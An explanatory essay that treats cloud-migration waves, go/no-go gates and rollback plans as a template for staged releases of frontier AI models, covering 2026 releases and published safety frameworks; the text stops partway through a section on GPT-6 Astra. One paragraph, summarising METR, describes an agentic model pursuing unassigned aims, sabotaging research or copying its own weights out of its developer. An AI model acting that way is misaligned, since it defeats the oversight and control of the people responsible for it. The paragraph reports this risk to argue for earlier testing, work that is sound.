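# Migration waves, go/no-go gates and rollback plans as a template for the staged release of AI models

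## What migration waves and staged model releases are

A cloud migration moves a company's software from computers it runs itself to computers it rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Companies with hundreds of applications move them in groups called waves. Before each wave, a named person or body makes a go/no-go decision to proceed, hold or stop. The team also has a rollback plan for returning to the old system if the new one fails.

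A staged model release is the AI industry's nearest equivalent to a migration wave. The developer gives a new model to a small group, watches what happens, and then widens access. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, this way in 2026. Migration teams stage their work so that a mistake takes down five servers instead of five hundred. AI developers also have to consider misuse, because a model that can find security holes for a bank can also find them for a thief. The methods look similar, but how much of migration practice still works when the danger is misuse is an open question.

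### A migration programme

According to AWS, companies migrate to cut maintenance, infrastructure and licence costs, to get newer operating systems with better security, and to leave upkeep to someone else. A deadline can also force the move. AWS's *Wave planning* has planners ask early on whether the company has a fixed date for leaving its data centre, or a contract for rented data-centre space that is about to run out. In *Guide for AWS large migrations*, Lu, Mukherjee and colleagues count a migration as large if it involves 300 or more servers, and they note that the difficulties of a project that size are new to most enterprises.

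AWS's *Phases of a large migration* divides the programme into three phases. In the assess phase, the company builds a business case, checks whether it is ready, and takes a first look at what it owns. In the mobilise phase, it fills the gaps that the assessment found by preparing its staff, settling its security arrangements and building a landing zone, the set of cloud accounts and networks into which the applications will move. The last phase is to migrate and modernise, and AWS advises moving an application before improving it.

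The last phase begins with one to three months of preparation, when teams write runbooks (step-by-step procedures) and test them until few errors remain. AWS compares the rest of the phase to a factory. A company that wants to move 1,000 servers in six months might start with 5 a week and work up to between 50 and 100. One team plans the waves and stays five waves ahead of the team that carries them out, so that there are always servers ready to move. The first couple of waves are usually small because the teams are still adjusting their runbooks.

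Each wave moves a set of workloads, which are applications with their servers and data. Teams group applications into waves largely by how they depend on one another. The team first confirms the target design for every application. It then plans the cutover, when live use switches from the old system to the new, and writes down the steps for going back. During pre-migration, engineers set up accounts, install replication tools, start copying data and test the new environment, and everyone taking part walks through the runbook in a dry run. At cutover, they stop the applications in the old location, synchronise the data one last time, have the business test the result, and go live. The migration team then stays available for a few days to fix what breaks, a period called hypercare. Finally, the team reviews its metrics, records what it learnt for the next wave and formally closes the current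 one.

AWS recommends keeping all this within 6 to 10 weeks and handling anything slower, such as an application that needs a complete rewrite, outside the waves. According to AWS's *About managing a large migration*, hypercare lasts only one to four days, after which the migration team hands the applications to the cloud operations team and the wave counts as complete. That is reasonable for problems that appear quickly, but some take longer. AWS warns that jobs that run only sporadically can be missing from the data planners use to map dependencies.

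### A staged release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines a staged release as one that proceeds gradually over a predetermined time, with intervals for work that reduces risk, such as watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. The intervals have no standard length, and substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months and sometimes years. Developers have no standard list of stages either, but recent releases follow a similar path, starting with the developer's own staff and expanding outward.

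*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argues that a model can cause harm while only its developer is using it. Thieves can steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. An employee can misuse the model. A model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own, may pursue aims that nobody gave it, and could sabotage research or copy its weights out of the company. Testing just before public launch is too late to prevent harm during internal use, so METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest.

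After giving their own staff access, developers have recently begun offering vetted organisations functions the public does not get, through trusted access programmes. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that roughly 50 partners had access to its Claude Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, to search their own code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Under the terms of Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. A partner may give access only to its internal security teams, must track which employees use the model, and may not share or resell it.

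Governments can influence who gets access to a model first. In June 2026, OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and started with a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the authorities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026).

Access widens from vetted partners to people who pay. Google took about two weeks to make that step with Gemini 4 Carbon. In late October, only vetted cyber defenders could use the model (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). On November 10, Google opened it to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The consumers were subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month in the US (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon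 to AI Ultra subscribers*).

At general availability, the stage at which any eligible customer can use a model, different customers can still get different functions. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class. Partners who already had the preview received Claude Mythos 5 instead, with some of the safeguards lifted. The arrangement continued with version 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. A wave in a model release can therefore be a group of functions as well as a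 group of users.

Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download, after which they cannot take the model back. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a cautious approach in which the developer first hosts the model on its own servers to learn what it can do, and publishes the weights only once it is confident that the systemic risk is minimal. Developers cannot always keep to this order. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights afterwards, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* they leaked 12 days later.

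### GPT-2 and after

OpenAI used the term "staged release" in 2019 for GPT-2, a model that writes text. It published the weights in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, a team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use it. Groups at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text.

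Cornell's respondents rated the credibility of the three larger models' output at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest model. It did so even though the Middlebury researchers had shown that people could tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it is hard to say how much the staged release contributed to that. In August OpenAI reported having spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI still completed its schedule, to give the field a test case of the full process.

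Developers now usually give more people access to a model in stages, whereas GPT-2 was open to everyone from the start and was released in successively larger versions. The model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or through an API, an interface for their own programs. The developer can therefore update or withdraw the model for everyone, which it could not do with the GPT-2 weights.

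*Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces this change and argues that the term has become vague, meaning little more than starting narrow and fixing the problems that turn up. It also sees little benefit in the practice, because few releases advance the frontier much and a developer that did everything else well, from risk assessment to monitoring, would hardly need stages. But it makes an exception for a time when fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic now considers models as capable as Mythos Preview advanced enough to be misused for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, which is close to that exception. Regulators have taken up the newer practice too. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers consider phased access among their safety measures, starting with registered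 API users and widening after successful monitoring.

### Downtime risk and capability risk

A migrated workload should do what it did before. Rehosting, or "lift and shift", moves an application to the cloud unchanged, and AWS advises against redesigning applications in the middle of a large migration. The old system is therefore the standard for comparison. If invoices were correct in the old data centre but are wrong in the cloud, that difference is enough to show that the migration has a fault. The typical harm is downtime. A service stops or works incorrectly, its users complain, and the team repairs it or switches back to the old system.

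Developers release a frontier model because it can do new things, and some of those new abilities are dangerous. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61.7% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. This difference from the old model is a selling point and also a reason to vet customers. Developers can compare a model with its predecessor to find out whether an ability has grown, but they need a separate standard to judge whether the growth is acceptable. One such standard is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that they define in advance.

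The harm also falls on different people. METR observes that the main risk from cars, toys and medical devices is to the consumer, whereas a powerful model can endanger people who never bought it. This makes the harm harder to notice. A company whose payroll system goes down will report it within the hour, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped to write the code. Operational monitoring wouldn't reveal the harm either, because the model was running normally.

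It is also hard to say before a model's release what to look for, whereas a migration team can at least list its servers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly for systems whose capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools attached and the software around them.

New models also fail in ordinary ways, and for those failures the old model is still a fair standard of comparison. tianpan.co's *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026) describes a team that had to withdraw a new language model and lost two sprints of work, although the model may have been better at most things. Software rollout methods apply to this kind of failure with modest changes.

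### Earlier borrowings from software rollout

Several authors have already made that transfer, mostly through canary releases, in which engineers send a small share of live traffic to a new version and compare it with the old one. tianpan.co recommends canary releases for features built on language models, with output quality in mind. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) addresses safety more directly. It pairs canary releases of AI agents with automatic rollback triggers, including alerts about leaked data and abnormal patterns of tool use.

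*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) applies the comparison to AI agents with physical bodies and shows where it fits poorly. Engineers cannot split traffic between versions when there is only one machine, so they run the new version in a simulator alongside the current one. To roll back, they restore the earlier version and then recheck the state of the system's policies. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) deals with models whose incoming data shift over time. The traffic used to compare versions is itself changing, and the new version may have learned the distortion it was supposed to correct. The paper notes that canary releases for such models have had little formal treatment.

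For frontier models, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) proposes releasing to trusted parties in stages, assessing risk before each significant deployment, and being willing not to release at all. Of these proposals, it is the closest to a go/no-go decision. But no one appears to have used a whole migration programme, with its waves, gates and rollback plans, as a template for releasing a model whose abilities are the hazard. Anyone making the comparison has to build it from the documents of both fields, which share a bias because much of the material comes from companies describing their own products. The AWS guides also set out what customers should do, with little on how often they manage it.

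## Dividing a release into waves

Planners of a migration wave first find out which applications have to move together, then put them in order. The first step is less familiar for AI models, and the order developers choose looks at first like the reverse of the one AWS recommends.

### Building a wave plan

The planners first list every application, the servers and storage it uses, and how the company intends to move it. Then they map dependencies, which AWS describes as difficult because no single source holds all the data. A discovery tool can record which programs exchange data but not how much delay they can tolerate, so the planners also interview the people who own and support each application.

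A dependency is hard if it matters where the components are located. For example, an application that needs near-instant answers from its database will run badly if only one of the two moves to the cloud. With a soft dependency, one component can move without the other. Scheduling can also create hard dependencies, for instance when two systems can only be moved during the same maintenance window. AWS uses the term "dependency group" for a set of applications that must move at the same time, and a wave contains one or more of these groups.

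AWS's *Task 5*, a set of instructions for wave planning, tells planners to turn dependencies into rules. In its examples, applications move together if they share a database, an owner or a patch window (the time set aside for updates). If an application matches any rule, all its servers join the group. Planners leave out services that every application uses, such as Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing logins. Counting Active Directory would put the whole company in one group, so engineers set it up in the cloud before the first wave.

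AWS recommends moving simple applications before complex ones, small before large, and test environments before live ones. An application with 10 users goes before one with 10,000, and the applications that earn the company's revenue go last. Each of the first five waves should have fewer than 10 servers. Later waves can grow to 50, about as many as four architects can move in a week if they move them unchanged. A company that moves nearly everything at once, as the British bank TSB did in 2018, has no later waves in which to apply what it learns.

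Planners schedule only four or five waves ahead because the inventory changes while applications await migration. Staff add and retire servers, and AWS warns that teams can discover unknown dependencies shortly before the migration or even during it. It advises keeping one authoritative record of what is in scope so that everyone affected learns of changes.

### An example with ten applications

A hypothetical wholesaler runs ten applications on 21 servers. Its planners score each application from 1 to 5 for complexity (how hard it is to move) and for criticality (how much damage a failure would do).

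| Application | Servers | Complexity | Criticality | Constraint | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | 1 |
| Room booking | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | 1 |
| Web shop (test copy) | 2 | 2 | 1 | None | 2 |
| Document archive | 2 | 1 | 2 | Large files, slow to copy | 2 |
| Payroll | 3 | 2 | 4 | Cannot move near payday | 3 |
| Web shop | 3 | 4 | 4 | Sends orders to order entry | 4 |
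| Order entry | 2 | 4 | 5 | Shared database | 5 |
| Stock control | 2 | 3 | 5 | Shared database | 5 |
| Invoicing | 2 | 3 | 5 | Shared database | 5 |
| Sales reports | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shared database | 5 |

The shared database has two servers of its own, which brings wave 5 to nine.

The sales reports read the shared database directly, so they have to wait for wave 5 with three applications that the wholesaler can't trade without, even though their scores alone would make them an ideal pilot. The web shop also depends on order entry, but that dependency is soft because the shop sends its orders through a queue and can tolerate a delay. It can therefore move a wave earlier.

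Wave 1 is the pilot. It lets the engineers rehearse the whole procedure on the staff handbook, which hardly anyone will miss if it goes offline for a day.

Suppose that a week before wave 3, someone discovers that payroll reads sales commissions directly from the shared database. Payroll has to join that group, which grows to 12 servers, more than AWS advises for an early wave. The group also has to follow payroll's calendar, so order entry can no longer move near a payday. The planners could accept this, or they could ask engineers to give payroll its own nightly copy of the commission data, which would make the dependency soft and restore the original plan.

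### Four ways to divide a model release

The simplest way to divide a model release is by user, as Project Glasswing and Google's Fairwind Program do. Google DeepMind says it gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is less selective. Users who pass higher levels of verification get access to more powerful capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

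Developers can also divide a release by function, as Anthropic did in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 uses classifiers (separate AI systems that look for misuse) to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so different groups of vetted users could receive different functions.

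OpenAI made a similar division in August with two tiers of its Daybreak programme. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as code review and malware analysis, while Daybreak Red adds offensive tasks and more advanced defensive ones. Dividing by function gets most of a model to the public quickly, but it leaves the hardest part for later. AWS describes a similar trade-off in migration waves organised by technical capability, which start sooner but create "pockets of complexity in later waves".

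A third way to divide a release is by product surface, the app or interface through which people reach the model. TestingCatalog reported in April that GPT-5.5 was starting in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Two months later the GPT-5.6 preview ran in Codex and the API but not in ChatGPT. The choice of surface affects who can use the model, because customers can build a model into their own products through an API and pass it on to people the developer has never vetted.

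The last way to divide a release is by model size, as with GPT-2. *GPT 5.6 release* (ndurner, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 became generally available, paid plans got the largest version, Sol, and free users got the smaller Terra and Luna. However, size is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that all three sizes improved strongly at cybersecurity tasks when given more time to reason, and OpenAI restricted all three during the preview.

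Some stages have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge extra from June 23 until it had enough computing capacity. A release plan should record each wave's purpose, because a wave meant to save capacity can end when new servers arrive, whereas one meant to limit misuse needs evidence about misuse before it can end.

### When access passes through someone else

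In a migration, two applications belong in the same wave if one can't work properly without the other nearby. The closest equivalent in a model release is access that passes from one group to another. If a company receives a model and offers it to its own customers, those customers are in the same wave as the company, whether or not the developer planned it.

Coding products can quickly spread a model from one partner to many users. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) lists GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, among the places where people could use GPT-5.6 from the first day of general availability. This didn't undermine the staged release, since the model was open to everyone by then. In an earlier wave, the same arrangement would have given a very large number of unvetted users access through one trusted partner.

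Cloud resellers are a harder case because a developer sees less of what happens on another company's platform. Glasswing participants could reach Mythos Preview directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI may limit its more permissive cyber models on such platforms because of the reduced visibility, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported. Anthropic instead requires more visibility by keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies.

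Such measures do for a model release what the nightly copy of the commission data did for the wholesaler. They let a developer give one party access without giving it to everyone connected to that party. Google's ban on sharing or reselling access under Fairwind is meant to do this too. Google DeepMind also requires partners to authenticate each user individually, with a phishing-resistant login, so a partner's staff can't share a single password.

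Sometimes the developer wants recipients to pass access on. In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities through the products of security companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). This could reach defenders who would never have applied for access themselves, but the release manager should then count every customer of those products as part of the wave.

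The inventory also has to include people who have access but aren't customers. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview without permission, and that they were able to do so partly because one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. An inventory that listed only the approved partners, of which there were about 50, would have missed that route.

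Safeguards, identity checks and logging resemble Active Directory in a migration, since every wave depends on them and they have to be in place before the first. Google opened the Fairwind Program on September 2 (the date on Flynn (2026), *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*), four weeks before it had Gemini 4 Argon to offer. Anthropic planned to test its new safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model that posed less risk than Mythos Preview. This is the closest any of these releases comes to AWS's low-risk pilot, although Anthropic was piloting the safeguards rather than the model.

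### Three releases in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7. It first gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's stated reason was that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to developers less committed to safety, and wanted defenders to start fixing vulnerabilities first. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

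The second wave began on June 2 and included organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public one week after the second wave began, and nine weeks after the first announcement. A government order soon forced it to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On October 6, Anthropic opened a larger version of its verification programme for security professionals, with three tiers of access. Anyone on a paid plan can apply, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

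On June 26, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in a limited preview requested by the US government. Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that the government had to clear customers first, and that OpenAI described a process of sending names and receiving feedback.

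OpenAI also had its own reasons for a phased release. The model hadn't crossed the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't account for every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also wanted to learn whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, on OpenAI's developer forum, dated the general launch to July 9, 13 days after the preview began. By the next day, the models were available in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*.

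Google also took 13 days to move Gemini 4 Argon from announcement to general availability. On September 30, Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced that the model was "rolling out soon". Google's internal teams and Fairwind partners, the first outside recipients, got a version without cyber guardrails. Developers, businesses and consumers would get access later, starting with paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers. Google said that releasing capabilities at this level safely required a phased approach, according to Zorz (2026), *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. It was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers. On October 13, a second post by Kavukcuoglu, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced that the model was available to everyone.

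None of the three developers published a plan like AWS's, with its four or five waves. Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google named the next groups at Argon's launch but gave no date for general availability. OpenAI promised wider access "in the coming weeks". The developers may have had fuller plans internally, and one reason not to announce dates is that a public date makes it harder to hold a wave back. But customers outside the first wave couldn't tell how long they would wait or what the developer needed to see before giving them access.

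### Who goes first

AWS advises companies to move their least important applications first. Anthropic and Google instead began their staged releases with organisations such as banks, hospitals and makers of operating systems, where a security failure could do enormous damage.

Both orders start where the risk is lowest, but the risks differ. A migration can break the application being moved, so it is safest to start with one that nobody needs much. A model that is good at hacking endangers the people its users might attack, so the safest first users are those least likely to misuse it. A vetted security team at a bank is therefore a better choice than an anonymous customer with nothing critical to protect. Defenders also gain the most from going first because they can fix their software before attackers have an equally good tool. An ordinary fault in the model poses little risk to their own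 systems as long as they use it to scan code and not to run a power station.

But unlike moving a staff handbook, the first wave of a model release can do harm, because even a small wave often contains the most dangerous version of the model. Google's defenders received Argon without the guardrails that the public version would have. If one of those partners suffers a break-in, the thief gets a less restricted model than a paying customer would. Keeping the wave small makes a break-in less likely but does little to limit the damage from one.

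GPT-5.6 doesn't fit the pattern. OpenAI described the model's first recipients as trusted partners rather than defenders, and complained that the process kept the model from defenders. The public got GPT-5.6 in July. Vetted defenders got the less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber only in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

A head start helps only if defenders can use it, and the early results from Glasswing are mixed. In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Patching went more slowly for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers,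 who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and that it was probably missing some patches. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Migration planners limit a wave to the number of servers their engineers can move. In the first weeks of Glasswing, however, the model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. A developer planning a wave for defenders should ask how many repairs the recipients and their suppliers can make, as well as how many organisations it can vet.

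Dividing a release by function can extend defenders' head start. Fable 5 reached the public before the 90 days were over, but its safeguards were meant to keep the hacking abilities from ordinary users, so defenders kept some of their advantage. How much they kept depends on how well the safeguards work and what other developers do. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without such safeguards.

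### The argument over unequal access

Waiting for a later wave can do more harm in a model release than in a migration. An application that migrates last keeps running in the old data centre, but a company without early access to a model may have to defend itself with weaker tools than its competitors have, against attackers who may soon have better ones.

The main objection is that a few AI companies now decide who gets this protection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Many of the first partners were among the world's largest technology companies, which already have big security teams. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a developer asked how to get early access "without being a f500 [Fortune 500 company] or famous person". The safeguards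 also hinder defenders who have only the public models. Axios reported that many were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models.

OpenAI complied with the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process under the executive order of June 2. Roytburg and Nolan quote critics who went further, including Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who described an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Critics warned that without published criteria or a way to appeal, the government could favour some companies over others and leave the losers no legal remedy.

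OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling its models sooner, and the delay it objected to lasted 13 days. The critics' point about criteria applies even to a short delay, because a company that doesn't know why it was refused can't fix the problem and reapply.

Some people outside the AI companies accept the restriction, including the software developer Simon Willison, who judged it necessary on the day it was announced (Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). People also don't need access themselves to benefit from a repair, which is a practical reply to the charge of favouring big firms. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and the owners of those devices are safer once they install the patch. This argument supports choosing the maintainers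 of widely used software first. It is weaker for a bank whose code nobody else runs, although the bank's customers still gain.

Anthropic agrees that the first groups were far too small for the task. It has written that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and that it was widening access as safeguards allowed. It has also given $4 million to open-source security organisations. This partly addresses the complaint about money, but it doesn't help a small company that wants to scan its own code.

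Weaker public models can do some of that work in the meantime. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, a scanning product open to anyone with an enterprise plan, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The open-source maintainers had patched far fewer flaws found by the stronger model, mainly because the companies were fixing their own code.

The objection is strongest when the developer picks recipients by invitation and weakest when anyone can apply under published conditions. By that measure, access became fairer during 2026, as Anthropic moved from a chosen list in April to a programme with open applications in October. Applicants still depend on the judgement of a company that also wants them as customers. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might ideally run large cybersecurity projects of this kind, but in October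 it was still running the verification programme itself.

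## Writing the gate criteria

Gate criteria are the conditions that must be met before the next move in a wave plan's sequence can start. A team should write them before it sees any test results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the results are.

### The gate before a migration wave

In wave 5, the hypothetical wholesaler moves order entry and everything that shares its database. Before the cutover, staff must be able to place, change and cancel an order in the cloud copy. If saving an order takes two seconds in the old data centre, it must take no longer in the cloud. The old and new databases must hold the same number of open orders, with the same total value. The security team has to approve the new accounts and networks, the support desk needs named people on duty for the first few days, and the engineers must have rehearsed the rollback. The business owner, probably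 the head of sales, signs off last.

AWS's *Creating a cutover runbook for application migration* (2024) has a template for this kind of list. The template's 15 pre-migration tasks include an approved change request, a tested network connection, a completed backup and a contact list for the application team. Each task has an owner and a completion date. AWS wants a success criterion for every step but lets the customer set the numbers.

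The team can't check everything beforehand. The final copy of the data exists only once the old system has stopped, so the wholesaler has to reconcile the databases again on the night of the cutover. AWS's runbook also includes two rounds of testing after the move, one by the engineers and one by the business.

The recovery time objective and the recovery point objective help to put numbers on the criteria. The first is the longest that a system may stay down after a failure, and the second is the longest stretch of recent data that the business can accept losing. Suppose the wholesaler sets the first at two hours and the second at 15 minutes for order entry. If the system fails at 2 pm, it has to be working again by 4 pm, with every order entered before 1:45 pm intact. A nightly backup can't meet the second objective, so the engineers have to copy the data continuously, and the gate should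 require them to show that the copy stays less than 15 minutes behind.

A service level objective is a target for how reliably a system works over a period, such as 99.9% availability over 30 days. The error budget is the amount of failure that the target leaves room for:

(1 − 0.999) × 30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43.2 minutes

An availability target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a rolling 30-day period, while 99.99% allows only 4.3 minutes. If order entry has already been down for 30 minutes under the 99.9% target, 13.2 minutes remain, and a careful team postpones risky changes until the outage drops out of the 30-day period. The gate should also state whether planned downtime counts, since the cutover alone could use up the whole allowance.

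An error budget works because the people who rely on the system have agreed to it. The head of sales may dislike losing 43 minutes of orders a month, but they can weigh this against the cost of a more reliable system.

### The gate before a model release

AI developers also check that a new model works. They have a separate gate for dangerous abilities, which they describe in published safety frameworks. At this gate, they assess whether the model has reached a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient for that level.

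OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at Critical creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

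A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, "without human intervention", it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also meets the threshold if, "given only a high level desired goal", it can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

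This is much harder to apply than 99.9% over 30 days, because OpenAI gives no number for "many" and no list of systems that count as hardened. To get closer to a measurement, it sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have crossed the line. For example, the threshold on a set of 322 virology questions is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then weighs the scores with other evidence.

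The same group uses a Safeguards Report to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. In it, OpenAI's staff list the ways this release could lead to severe harm, match each one to safeguards, assess how well those work, and estimate the remaining risk. For misuse, they can argue that users won't be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch those who do before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access won't misuse it. A release to a first wave of vetted partners relies heavily on the last argument. The group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.

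OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does not state how much remaining risk is too much. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds this version better organised than the old one but objects that its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a similar structure but an even looser threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by helping attackers with "high impact cyber attacks" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google sets alert thresholds slightly lower so that a model doesn't reach the main threshold unnoticed between assessments. If a model reaches the main threshold, staff must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can consider how well the safeguards work, how large the release is, what other public models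 can do, and how often people have misused similar models.

Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk outside release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable. The exemption is based on the assumption that a small release is safer, which is weaker when the first group gets a less restricted model than the public will, as Google's partners did with Gemini 4 Argon.

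Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, is less of a gate for any single release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. A new model gets its own analysis only if it is significantly more capable than those already analysed. The standard for safeguards is a "strong argument", for instance that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

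The policy's table of thresholds covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It sets no threshold for cyberattacks, although they were Anthropic's main public reason for restricting Mythos Preview, the most prominent staged release of 2026. The threshold for automated research is unusually concrete. One way to meet it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

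### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, was the first model the company placed at the Critical level. OpenAI first warned on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that after several days of strong test results it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold for cybersecurity. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra had crossed it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

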